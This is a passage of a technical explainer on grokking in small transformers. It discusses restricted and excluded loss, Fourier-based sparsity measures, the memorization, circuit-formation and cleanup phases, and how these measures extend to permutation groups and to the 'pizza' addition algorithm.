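The leak occurs because the memorized answers are correct. A single memorized cell in a random place would keep only $10/12{,}769$, or 0.08 percent, of its height in the ten retained waves. But the 34 cells for one answer all lie on the same stripe, so their contributions add up. Wrong answers on test pairs are scattered over the grid. In the worked example, each answer is wrongly assigned to about 80 test pairs, whose contributions mostly cancel, leaving noise of about 0.2 percent of $m$.

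The leak grows in proportion to the number of key frequencies, so the separation would fail in a network that used many of them. The modulo 23 network of He and colleagues, described above, used all 11 available frequencies. Keeping all 11 waves and the constant is equivalent to replacing each logit with its average over all pairs with the same sum. For a pure lookup table containing 30 percent of the pairs, that average is $0.3m$ for the right answer and zero for the others. With $m = 16$, the table would have a restricted loss of 0.17, compared with 3.14 for guessing among 23 answers, although it gets no unseen pair right. A low restricted loss in such a network would be very weak evidence of generalization.

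All of this assumes a table whose entries are independent. Nobody has worked out in comparable detail how a real transformer stores its memorized answers. A circuit that compresses them could leak more or less than 2.7 percent.

### Supporting measures

Nanda and colleagues track two further numbers that need no ablation. One is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Here it measures how unevenly a table of weights spreads its size over the Fourier waves. Sort the $n$ sizes from smallest to largest as $x_1 \le \dots \le x_n$. Then

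$$\text{Gini} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i - n - 1)\,x_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i}.$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all waves are equally strong and approaches 1 when one wave has all the strength and the others have none. With 56 frequencies, of which five are ten times as strong as the rest, it is 0.41. If the other 51 shrink to zero, it reaches 0.91. Nanda and colleagues compute it for the embedding and for the neuron-to-logit map. A rising coefficient means that the weights are concentrating on fewer waves, regardless of which ones.

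The other number is the sum of squared weights, $\sum_i w_i^2$, over the whole network. It shows the effect of weight decay and isn't specific to the addition task or to waves.

Two more quantities come almost for free from step 4. Balcells computes the share of the logits' variance that the key waves explain. For answer $c$, this is $\sum_{k\in K}\tfrac12\bigl(A_k(c)^2 + B_k(c)^2\bigr)$ divided by the variance of $L_c$ over all pairs, averaged over the answers. It needs no correct answers at all. Nanda and colleagues also follow the strength $\alpha_k$ of each cosine in the formula for the logits, which equals

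$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_c\bigl[A_k(c)\cos(w_k c) + B_k(c)\sin(w_k c)\bigr].$$

Plotting one $\alpha_k$ per key frequency shows whether the waves grow together or one after another, which a single loss cannot show.

Excluded loss has a variant that avoids choosing key frequencies. Delete the waves of one frequency, compute the training loss, put them back, and do the same for the next frequency until all 56 have had a turn. The measure is the largest of the 56 losses:

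$$\max_{1\le k\le 56}\ \text{training loss of}\ \bigl[L_c(a,b) - A_k(c)\cos(w_k(a+b)) - B_k(c)\sin(w_k(a+b))\bigr].$$

Deleting a frequency that the network doesn't use changes almost nothing, so the maximum comes from the frequency the network depends on most. For the lookup table, deleting a single frequency reduces $m$ by only about 0.5 percent. Nanda and colleagues mention this variant in a footnote and report that its curves look broadly similar to those of the ordinary version.

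Excluded loss has a smaller range when only one frequency is removed, because a network that relies on five frequencies still gives mostly right answers with the other four. Balcells tested something close to this on the finished network by removing the contribution of each frequency's group of neurons in turn. The loss over all pairs rose from $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to between 0.0002 (for frequency 14) and 0.024 (for frequency 52). The loss rose at least a thousandfold in each case, but stayed far below the 5 or more reached when all the key waves are missing.

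The measures differ in what someone must have before computing them:

| Measure | Key frequencies from the finished network | Logits for every input pair | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loss | yes | yes | yes |
| Excluded loss | yes | yes | training pairs only |
| Largest excluded loss over 56 frequencies | no | yes | training pairs only |
| Variance explained by key waves | yes | yes | no |
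| Gini coefficient | no | no | no |
| Sum of squared weights | no | no | no |

### Hindsight and the full grid

Because $K$ comes from the last checkpoint, ordinary restricted and excluded loss can be computed only after training ends. For a network this small, the wait is short. 575-lab reports that a full 40,000-epoch run takes about 21 minutes on an L4 graphics processor and roughly three hours without one. For a large model, a measure available only after training would be useless as a warning.

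Choosing the key frequencies in hindsight also affects what the measures count. A network might build up waves at some frequency for a few thousand epochs and later lose them. Restricted loss would omit those waves, while excluded loss would include them, so their contribution would be counted as memorization. There is also a selection effect, because the key frequencies come from 56 candidates and may have been slightly stronger from the start by chance. Calculating restricted loss for several random sets of five frequencies would show how much of an early decline is specific to the key frequencies.

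Taking the maximum over all 56 frequencies makes it unnecessary to know which ones the network ends up using. The measure still relies on knowing that the network adds using waves in $a+b$, which was also learned by analyzing a trained network. The Gini coefficient relies on this knowledge too, since it measures concentration in the Fourier basis. Of the measures in the table, only the sum of squared weights assumes nothing about the algorithm, but it is also the least specific.

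The other demanding requirement is the full grid of input pairs. Modulo 113, the grid has 12,769 pairs, which the network can process in a single pass. It would have 1.44 million inputs for adding three numbers modulo 113, and ten billion for ordinary addition of two numbers below 100,000.

Least squares can instead estimate the waves from a sample, since each answer has only 11 unknowns, the constant and ten wave strengths. To keep the leak small, the sample has to include pairs that the network has not trained on. On training pairs alone, a perfect lookup table and a perfect adding algorithm give exactly the same answers, and the factor $f$ drops out of the leak formula. The share of the table mistaken for the algorithm then rises from 2.7 percent to $10/113$, or 8.8 percent.

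## What do the measures show over a training run?

In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, the Fourier multiplication algorithm takes shape over about 8,000 epochs in which test loss hardly moves. Restricted loss, excluded loss and the two supporting measures split the run into three phases:

| | Memorization (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
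| Training loss | falls | flat | ends slightly lower |
| Test loss | high | flat and high | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls with training loss | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Gini coefficients | nearly flat | rise slowly | rise sharply |
| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

During memorization, deleting the key waves from the logits does not worsen the network's performance on the training pairs, so its correct answers there must come from other parts of the logits. The weights also grow in this period. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) reran the same setup in *Omnigrok* and found that the total size of the weights peaks while the network is overfitting and ends up below its starting value once the network generalizes.

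From epoch 1,400, excluded loss rises while training loss stays flat, so the model's answers on the training data depend increasingly on the key waves. Restricted loss starts to fall, so the waves alone also give better answers. Nanda and colleagues also plotted the strength of the five cosines in the logit formula, and each grows gradually. Deleting the five frequencies one at a time instead of together shows the same gradual shift.

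At about epoch 9,400, test loss starts to drop sharply. The restricted loss curve bends at the same point and keeps falling. The weights shrink quickly and concentrate on fewer waves. Training loss also settles at a lower level, according to *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), the first write-up of this work.

After epoch 14,000 the network is stable until the published run ends at 40,000. The original run continued to 50,000, and Nanda and Lieberum saw another small change at about epoch 43,000. Training loss and the loss from the key waves fell, test loss rose, and the attention heads began to attend to the equals sign, which they had previously ignored. Nanda and Lieberum did not investigate this change and analyzed the weights from before it happened. So the three phases may not cover all of training, even for this network.

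### Why test loss falls last

Test loss doesn't fall until cleanup, after the generalizing circuit has been improving for thousands of epochs. This can happen as it does in the previous section's two-circuit example, where test accuracy stays at zero until the generalizing circuit's logits outgrow those that the memorizing circuit gives to wrong answers on unseen pairs.

Restricted accuracy, the share of pairs that the network gets right when only the key waves remain, supports this explanation because it rises before ordinary test accuracy does. The circuit could already answer many unseen pairs, but the rest of the network was interfering with its output.

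In the real run, excluded loss stops rising before test loss starts to drop, whereas in the example most of the rise comes after test loss collapses. Deleting the key waves at epoch 9,400 therefore hurt the training answers about as much as deleting them at the end of cleanup. By then, the rest of the logits no longer helped much on the training pairs but still hurt the answers on the test pairs. This is possible because training constrains the logits only on the training pairs, so leftover memorized weights can cause large errors elsewhere after they stop being useful. The steep fall in the weights during cleanup fits that reading, but the loss curves alone can't confirm it.

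### Curves and interpretation

The ablations support the fairly narrow claim that, from about epoch 1,400, the network relies increasingly on the waves it ends up using, and that those waves alone give better and better answers. Much of the rest of the three-phase account is interpretation.

The name "cleanup" is an interpretation, because none of the curves tracks the memorizing circuit by itself. Excluded loss reflects everything outside the key waves, not only memorized answers. A falling sum of squared weights shows that the weights are shrinking overall, but not in which part of the network.

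Nanda and colleagues infer from the falling weights that circuit formation "likely happens due to weight decay". They argue that weight decay favors the generalizing circuit because that circuit reaches the same loss with smaller weights. A fall in the weights while the circuit forms is weak evidence of a cause, and the runs with altered regularization, described below, are a better test. Nanda and Lieberum were confident about the algorithm but called their explanation of how and why it develops "shakier".

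The boundaries between phases also depend on which curves are used to define them. He et al. divide a grokking run into a memorization stage and two generalization stages, in which weight decay prunes leftover noise and refines the features into a sparse set of waves. In their account, the network memorizes through a disturbed version of the same competition between frequencies that produces the algorithm when it trains on all the data. The useful waves would therefore begin to form before epoch 1,400.

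The accounts are compatible, because waves can be present in the weights before they affect the logits. Nanda and Lieberum cite a supporting observation by Eric Michaud. In the trained network, the two main directions of the embedding arrange the numbers in a circle, and projecting the untrained embedding onto the same directions already gives a rough circle. Training may have amplified directions that were good by chance. However, the directions were chosen after training, which makes finding a resemblance more likely.

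### Other seeds, data and network sizes

The same phases appear in the four other networks that Nanda and colleagues trained from different random seeds. All five networks finish memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happen at different times in each, so the end of memorization doesn't predict when a network will generalize. In every run, restricted loss falls before test loss.

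Models trained on 60 percent or more of the pairs generalize immediately, while those trained on 10 or 20 percent do not generalize. Between these fractions, models take longer to generalize when trained on less data, although training loss falls at about the same rate at every fraction.

The networks that generalize at once also learn the Fourier multiplication algorithm, with two to four key frequencies, so learning it does not require grokking. The sum of cosines explains 96 to 99 percent of the variance in the logits of the networks trained on 60, 70 and 90 percent of the pairs, but only 64 percent in the network trained on 80 percent, which has just two key frequencies. The key waves may leave out much of what that network computes.

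Changing the modulus changes the number of training pairs too, since Nanda and colleagues kept the share at 30 percent:

| Modulus | Training pairs | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 843 | 1 | never generalizes |
| 53 | 843 | 5 | groks |
| 109 | 3,564 | 1 | groks, like 113 |
| 113 | 3,831 | 1 | groks |
| 401 | 48,240 | six values from 0.3 to 8 | generalizes at once |

Reducing the training data did not produce grokking at modulus 401 either. Networks trained on 5 or 10 percent of the pairs overfitted and never generalized, and those trained on 20 percent generalized at once. Ten percent of that grid is about 16,000 pairs, more than the whole grid for modulus 113, so the number of examples alone does not determine the outcome. The experiments did not cover fractions between 10 and 20 percent, where a delay might appear.

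Two-layer transformers also grok to some degree, but slingshots complicate their curves. A slingshot is a sudden disturbance in training, with a spike in the loss, that adaptive optimizers such as AdamW can produce. Nanda and Lieberum traced one cause to 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds the tiny losses on some well-memorized pairs to zero and in effect removes those pairs from the training set until the network gets them wrong again. Grokking does not require slingshots, since many of the one-layer networks grok without them.

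Nanda and colleagues show excluded loss for a single two-layer network, where it rises fairly smoothly before test loss falls. There is less evidence here than for one layer. The five two-layer networks also ended with higher test losses, between about $10^{-6}$ and 0.065, compared with about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ for one layer.

### Other kinds of regularization

Nanda and colleagues trained a network without weight decay, and it did not grok. It memorized the training pairs, but its excluded loss never rose, so as far as this measure can detect, it formed no generalizing circuit. The run also shows that excluded loss does not rise simply because training continues.

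Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay, at a rate of 0.2 or 0.5, grokked on all three seeds. An L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the loss, produced no grokking at any of three strengths. Nanda and colleagues speculate that dropout and weight decay both encourage a network to spread its computation over many neurons, as the Fourier algorithm requires, while an L1 penalty encourages it to use few.

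The measures are harder to apply to the dropout networks. Their embeddings are not sparse in the Fourier basis, with Gini coefficients of 0.19 to 0.26, compared with 0.75 or more in most of the one-layer networks trained with weight decay at modulus 109 or 113. Grokking therefore does not always come with a sharp rise in the Gini coefficient. Networks with a dropout rate of 0.2 also use eight or nine key frequencies. By the calculation in the previous section, nine frequencies would let 4.8 percent of a memorized lookup table leak into the restricted logits, compared with 2.7 percent for five.

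The appendix of Nanda and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about how weight decay affects the timing of grokking. The text and the caption of the plotted runs both state that smaller weight decay slows grokking. But the epoch counts in the same passage rise with weight decay, with 3,000 epochs at 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at 1.0 and 20,000 at 3.0.

The epoch counts for weight decays of 0.3 and 3.0 are almost certainly swapped. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark trained the same network at many weight decays and found that the time to generalize is inversely proportional to weight decay, over roughly two orders of magnitude. If a network needs 5,000 to 10,000 epochs at 1.0, this rule gives 17,000 to 33,000 epochs at 0.3 and 1,700 to 3,300 at 3.0, which matches the swapped counts.

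Later experiments also found that the delay shrinks as weight decay increases. In *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026), the delay in one-layer transformers that add modulo 53 scales as weight decay to the power −1.02, with 12 seeds per setting. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) found an inverse relation across 293 runs in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*. They restrict their theory to a middle range of weight decay, because too little leaves the memorized solution almost unchanged and too much stops the network from reaching a low loss.

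### Progress while training loss is level

In the runs above, training loss is judged "flat" from a plot, and it is already tiny. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, tested more strictly whether a network that has fitted its training data can keep improving its features while its training loss stays nearly level at a clearly positive value. They defined the variation in loss over a window of training as the largest value divided by the smallest, minus one, and checked it at every update.

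The main network has one hidden layer of 512 neurons and adds modulo 31. It trains on 768 of the 961 input pairs, with the other 193 held out. The training rule is unusual in that, apart from weight decay, each update moves the weights by a fixed distance, however small the gradient is. The weights may therefore still be moving when the loss is flat.

They used two measures. The Fourier fraction is the share of the variation in the hidden neurons' activity that depends only on the sum. Let $h_n(a,b)$ be the activation of neuron $n$, let $\bar h_n$ be its average over all pairs, and let $\bar h_n(s)$ be its average over the pairs that add up to $s$. Then

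$$A_H = \frac{\sum_n\sum_{a,b}\bigl(\bar h_n(a+b) - \bar h_n\bigr)^2}{\sum_n\sum_{a,b}\bigl(h_n(a,b) - \bar h_n\bigr)^2}.$$

This measure is 1 if every neuron responds only to $a+b$. Unlike restricted loss, it counts waves in $a+b$ at every frequency, so it needs no key frequencies from the finished network. It still requires the full grid of inputs and knowing that the answer depends on the sum. A random pattern of activity would score about $1/(p+1)$ for modulus $p$, or 0.031 here. Even an ideal network with squared activations scores only 0.4, because squaring also produces waves in $a-b$, $2a$ and $2b$.

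A high Fourier fraction doesn't guarantee that the features are good enough to produce correct answers. The train-only refit tests this directly. At a checkpoint, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan freeze the hidden neurons and fit a new output layer to the training pairs alone, using ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). They then score it on the held-out pairs. The new layer never goes back into the network, so it doesn't affect training.

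They chose the window, updates 4,500 to 12,000, from development runs and then trained 20 new networks with fresh weights and fresh training sets. Every run showed the same pattern:

| | Range over the 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Training accuracy in the window | 100% at every update |
| Variation in training loss | 6.3 to 7.8% |
| Held-out accuracy, start of window | 0% |
| Held-out accuracy, end of window | 91.7 to 98.4% |
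| Fourier fraction, start of window | 0.018 to 0.020 |
| Fourier fraction, end of window | 0.115 to 0.116 |
| Refit first reaches 90% on held-out pairs | update 6,500 |
| Network first reaches 90% on held-out pairs | updates 9,631 to 11,665 |

The refit was ahead of the network by more than 3,000 updates in every run. The training loss in the window was about 1.5, well below the 3.43 that uniform guessing among 31 answers would give, but far from zero.

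Most of the sixfold rise in the Fourier fraction came from other activity shrinking, which resembles cleanup more than circuit formation. The numerator, the part of the activity that depends on the sum, grew by only 22 to 31 percent, while the denominator, the total variation, fell to about a fifth of its value at the start of the window. The refit's accuracy is similarly ambiguous because its penalty on large weights is fixed, which makes the accuracy depend on the scale of the features as well as their structure.

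The loss also changed slightly, peaking inside the window and then falling by 1.5 to 3.4 percent while held-out accuracy climbed from 10 to 90 percent. To check whether the recovery needs that small fall, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan preregistered a test using modulus 23. At least 18 of 20 runs had to reach 90 percent held-out accuracy with essentially no decrease in loss. Only 10 did, so the test failed. A second preregistered test applied the same criterion to reaching 50 percent accuracy, and all 20 new runs met it. They therefore confirmed that held-out accuracy can reach 50 percent with essentially no fall in training loss.

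The recipe needs tuning. Networks with three, four and five hidden layers met a similar joint criterion modulo 31 in 117 of 120 runs, after adjustments to the last layer's learning rate. Networks with one hidden layer met it in 9 of 10 runs at modulus 23, 4 of 10 at modulus 31, and 0 of 10 at each of 47, 61 and 101.

They also trained a one-layer transformer, modeled on Nanda and colleagues', on 20 percent of the pairs modulo 113. In all ten runs, training loss fell by 7 to 10 percent while held-out accuracy rose. They then multiplied the logits by a trained factor that decays slowly from 2 toward 1. With this change, training loss rose by a median of 33 percent during the recovery, and in all ten runs the model answered every training pair correctly at every check inside the scoring window. No run met the criterion when the factor was held constant, so the added factor caused the rise in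 loss.

The ordinary refit reached 50 percent accuracy a median of 1,200 updates after this transformer did. It gives all 56 frequencies equal weight, while the network uses only 7 to 13 of them at that point. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan limited the refit to the eight frequencies strongest on the training pairs, it led the network in all ten runs, by a median of 700 updates. Limiting the network's own logits to the same eight frequencies gave about the same lead. This measure closely resembles restricted accuracy, and because the frequencies are chosen using only training data, the result shows that the early signal in Nanda and colleagues' run is not just due to hindsight.

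Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove two theorems about networks with one hidden layer. In the first, the training set is the pairs where $b-a$ is a nonzero square modulo $p$, which are just under half of all pairs. For every prime $p$ of at least 101 and a sufficiently wide network, training accuracy stays perfect and the loss stays within 0.0201 of $\log p$, the loss of uniform guessing. Meanwhile, held-out accuracy rises from 0 to 100 percent and the Fourier fraction rises by more than 0.0998. In the second, the training set is a random 80 percent of the pairs, and the result holds for sufficiently large primes, with high probability over the choice of pairs. The loss can stay within 5 percent of any chosen positive level. The refit is accurate from the first update, but the network becomes accurate only at the last.

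Both theorems assume that training starts from specially constructed weights, or from some possibly tiny region around them. Neither shows that training from ordinary random weights ever gets there. They also require much wider networks than are normally used. The structured case needs at least 515,302 hidden neurons at modulus 101.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan tried the structured training set and update rule with random starting weights and 512 neurons. By update 40,000, the refit answered every held-out pair correctly, but the network itself got only 25 to 47 percent of them right and still got 2 to 14 training pairs wrong.

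## Do the measures work for other tasks and other algorithms?

Restricted and excluded loss can be applied to another task once someone knows the algorithm that networks learn for it. The only choice specific to modular addition is treating waves in $a+b$ as the part to keep or delete. For a new task, an analyst has to find the corresponding part in a trained network.

### Composing permutations

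*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extends this work to groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to give an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element must leave every other unchanged when combined with it, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The integers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called $S_5$, where combining two permutations means doing one after the other.

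A representation assigns a square matrix to each element, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For addition modulo 4, the number 1 can be a quarter turn:

$$\rho(1) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \rho(1)\rho(1) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \rho(2).$$

Rotations combine the way numbers add, so two quarter turns make a half turn, just as 1 + 1 = 2. Modulo 113, the number $a$ becomes a rotation by the angle $w_k a$, so each frequency $k$ gives its own representation. $S_5$ has seven basic representations instead of frequencies. The sign representation assigns $+1$ to permutations made of an even number of swaps and $-1$ to the others, while the standard representation assigns each permutation a $4 \times 4$ matrix.

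According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives answer $c$ a logit equal to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. The trace is largest when $c = ab$, because the product is then the identity matrix. For rotations the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the Fourier multiplication algorithm is a special case.

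Their main network has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and trains on 40 percent of the 14,400 pairs of elements of $S_5$. It uses the sign and standard representations. A weighted sum of the traces of these two representations explains 84.8 percent of the variance in the logits, and the loss computed from that sum alone is 70 percent lower than the network's loss.

The matrices $\rho(ab)$ have 16 entries in the standard representation and one in the sign representation, and 17 of the hidden layer's 128 dimensions carry them. Chughtai and colleagues compute restricted loss by keeping only those 17 dimensions and passing them through the output weights. For excluded loss, they delete the 17 dimensions and measure the network's loss on its training pairs. This splits the neurons' activity, whereas the method for addition splits the logits. As they point out, their approach assumes that the memorizing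 circuit has no preferred directions among the neurons.

The curves divide training into the same three phases, but on a different timescale:

| | Addition modulo 113 | Composition in $S_5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | epochs 0–1,400 | 0–2,000 |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | 2,200–87,000 |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | 87,000–120,000 |

Excluded loss rises and the weights shrink throughout circuit formation, as they do for addition. In $S_5$, however, restricted loss starts to fall only by the end of circuit formation, so for much of that phase only excluded loss, of the two, shows progress.

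This lag probably comes from the order in which the network learns its representations. The sign representation shows up in the logits at about epoch 250, but the standard one only at about epoch 50,000. The sign only determines whether the answer is an even or odd permutation, which leaves 60 of the 120 answers equally likely. With the sign alone, restricted loss cannot fall below $\log 60 = 4.09$, slightly better than the 4.79 from guessing. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) reports the same order in 20 runs on $S_5$. At step 10,000, the sign representation made up 96 percent of the part of the logits that follows the group's structure, but the median run did not generalize until about step 64,000.

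A network can also generalize in stages. When Chughtai and colleagues trained their main network from another random seed, test loss fell, leveled off while the network learned a five-dimensional representation, and then fell again.

They repeated the analysis on seven groups, with four seeds each, using both the one-hidden-layer network and a transformer. These are some of the average losses at the end of training:

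| Task and network | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_5$, one hidden layer | $1.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 11.7 |
| $S_5$, transformer | $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $4.4 \times 10^{-9}$ | 17.8 |
| Addition modulo 113, one hidden layer | $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.007 | 6.0 |
| Addition modulo 113, transformer | $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.021 | 9.4 |
| Addition modulo 118, transformer | $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.26 | 15.9 |

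Excluded loss ends high in every case, as expected. Restricted loss ends below test loss for $S_5$ but far above it for addition, the task that Nanda and colleagues invented it for. The average restricted loss for addition modulo 118 comes almost entirely from one network with a restricted loss of 1.01. In these addition networks, the directions kept when computing restricted loss leave out something that the network uses. One candidate is a frequency that contributes too little to pass the cutoff for a key representation.

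Small groups also make it harder to separate memorized answers from the algorithm. The leak calculation for addition generalizes to any group. If a lookup table covers a fraction $f$ of the pairs, splitting the logits puts a share $fD/n$ of the table on the algorithm's side, where $n$ is the number of elements and $D$ is the number of independent matrix entries in the key representations. A rotation matrix has two independent entries, a cosine and a sine, so the five key frequencies modulo 113 give $D = 10$ and the 2.7 percent leak found earlier. For $S_5$ with the sign and standard representations, the formula gives $0.4 \times 17/120$, or 5.7 percent. One of the $S_5$ networks used four representations with 58 independent entries in total, which would raise the leak to 19 percent.

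### Two explanations of one network

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on permutations and concluded that the only matrices it multiplies are the one-number sign matrices. In their account, the neurons sort permutations into cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 permutations of five objects that leave object 5 in place. Its cosets divide the whole group into equal-sized sets, here five sets that each contain the permutations sending object 5 to a particular position. The logit of $c$ reflects how many cosets $c$ shares with $ab$.

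Stander and colleagues prove that such counts correlate with the traces of the representations, so restricted loss should fall during training under either account. The $S_5$ curves are good evidence that a structured solution grows before test loss drops, but they can't show which of the two mechanisms produces it.

Stander and colleagues derive a measure from the coset account. For a given neuron and subgroup, they add up the variance of the neuron's input within each coset and divide by its total variance. The ratio is near zero if the neuron responds only to a permutation's coset. For one neuron, it fell from 2.96 at step 100,000 to below $10^{-5}$ at step 130,000. In a typical run, the median over neurons drops rapidly as validation loss approaches a small value, so this measure gives less warning than excluded loss.

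*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts left much of the networks' internal structure unexplained, and offers a third that combines them. It backs this account with proofs about the performance of a large fraction of the networks it examines, but many of the others do not fit the account.

### Other arithmetic operations

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) tried measures that require less knowledge of the algorithm. They trained one-layer transformers on many operations modulo 97, usually on 30 percent of the pairs, and tracked two numbers computed from the Fourier transform of the weights.

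Fourier Frequency Density is the share of cosine and sine components that are more than half as large as the largest component of their kind. It is low when a few frequencies dominate. For the Fourier Coefficient Ratio, they take the sizes of the cosine and sine at each frequency, divide the smaller by the larger, and average over frequencies. It is low when most frequencies have mainly a cosine or mainly a sine. In the embedding, the two numbers behave as follows when a network groks:

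| Operation | Frequency density | Coefficient ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ and $a-b$ | falls | stays high |
| $a \times b$ | stays at 1 | falls |
| $ab+b$ | falls | falls |
| $a^n+b^n$ | falls more for odd $n$ | falls more for even $n$ |
| $(a+b)^n$ | falls | falls significantly for even $n$ |

Multiplication shows why a measure of sparsity can miss a regular algorithm. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. A single wave in the exponent spreads evenly over all frequencies when the numbers are in their usual order, so the density stays at 1 if the analyst takes the Fourier transform of the weights in that order.

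For $a^2+ab+b^2$, the density did not change during training and test accuracy reached only 34 percent. That operation needed 80 percent of the table to grok. This is a useful check that the measures stay flat when the model does not generalize.

These numbers are weaker evidence than restricted and excluded loss, for three reasons. They change at almost the same time as test accuracy, so they give little sign of earlier progress. Their timing also depends on the cutoff. With a lower cutoff, the density for $a+b$, $a-b$ and $ab+b$ starts to fall only after test accuracy has reached 100 percent. Furuta and colleagues also found that networks with a frozen random embedding grok on addition, subtraction and multiplication. In those networks, any measure computed from the embedding stays constant throughout training.

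Furuta and colleagues also calculated restricted loss for fully trained addition and subtraction networks. For addition, it was $5.0 \times 10^{-8}$, half the training loss. For subtraction, it was 0.71, compared with a training loss of $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$. Putting back the other frequencies lowered the subtraction loss only to 0.56. Putting back the residual, the part of the logits that belongs to none of the frequencies, lowered it to $5.3 \times 10^{-6}$. They conclude that subtraction networks keep useful information in all parts of the logits.

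### A network that adds by another method

Transformers can learn more than one algorithm even for modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found that those with constant attention use a different algorithm from Fourier multiplication. The paper calls this algorithm the pizza and Fourier multiplication the clock.

A pizza network also places $a$ and $b$ on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. The line from the center through this midpoint determines $a+b$. The midpoint's distance from the center is $\lvert\cos(w(a-b)/2)\rvert$, which is 1 when the numbers coincide and 0 when they are on opposite sides of the circle. This distance carries through to the logits:

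$$z_c = \lvert\cos(w(a-b)/2)\rvert\,\cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

Zhong and colleagues checked the formula by isolating one circle at a time in a trained network. The pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the logits, and the clock formula about 75 percent.

What would the standard measures show for such a network? Restricted loss keeps only waves in $a+b$. Pairs with the same sum have every possible difference $a-b$, so keeping those waves replaces the distance factor with its average, $2/\pi$ or about 0.637. The Fourier series of the factor shows where the rest goes:

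$$\lvert\cos(x/2)\rvert = \frac{2}{\pi} + \frac{4}{3\pi}\cos x - \frac{4}{15\pi}\cos 2x + \dots$$

With $x = w(a-b)$, multiplying by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ gives

$$z_c = \frac{2}{\pi}\cos(w(a+b-c)) + \frac{2}{3\pi}\bigl[\cos(w(2a-c)) + \cos(w(2b-c))\bigr] + \dots$$

The full logits have a mean square of $1/4$. The first term, which contains the waves in $a+b$, has a mean square of $2/\pi^2$, so it carries $8/\pi^2$, or 81 percent, of the power. The two terms in brackets carry another 18 percent. They produce false peaks at $c = 2a$ and $c = 2b$, each a third as high as the true peak, and these peaks remain in the excluded logits.

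This split has different effects on different pairs. For a single circle of strength 1, the logit of the right answer is:

| Angle between $a$ and $b$ | Full logits | Restricted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.637 | 0.363 |
| 90° | 0.707 | 0.637 | 0.070 |
| 120° | 0.5 | 0.637 | −0.137 |
| 180° | 0 | 0.637 | −0.637 |

The restricted column is the same for every pair, although the network gives no useful answer for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in their pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8 percent overall and zero at certain values of $a-b$. Restricted loss would hide this weakness. The excluded logits should contain only memorized answers, but they still favor the right answer whenever the angle is below about 101 degrees, even on pairs the network has never seen.

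Comparing restricted loss with the network's own loss would not reveal the problem. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits, so if several pairs have the same right answer, the loss of their averaged logits is never higher than the average of their losses. For an ideal pizza network, the restricted logits are exactly such averages, so the restricted loss over all pairs cannot exceed the ordinary loss, and an analyst could easily mistake the deleted part for noise.

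The same argument applies to the subtraction result. If Furuta and colleagues had kept the average logit of each answer and the waves in $a-b$ at every frequency, the loss should have stayed close to zero. They found a loss of 0.56, which probably means that their split left something else out, so the result is weak evidence that subtraction networks use a different algorithm.

Pizza networks also contain a second circuit that the standard measures would misclassify. Zhong and colleagues found that each circle comes with a companion whose contribution is proportional to $-\cos(w(2a-c)) - \cos(w(2b-c))$. This cancels the false peaks, which have the same form but the opposite sign. Because none of the companion's contribution is a wave in $a+b$, all of it would count toward the memorized part. The companions matter little in the finished network, and Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they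 form early and that weight decay later prunes them. If so, their disappearance would look like the removal of memorized answers.

Restricted loss therefore tests a hypothesis about the algorithm as well as measuring the network's progress. For a pizza network, an analyst can instead project the logits onto $\lvert\cos(w(a-b)/2)\rvert\cos(w(a+b))$ and the matching sine pattern. To choose between the two versions, the analyst can use a test from Zhong and colleagues, which divides the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same $a-b$ by its spread over all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 in their pizza network and 0.85 in their clock network.

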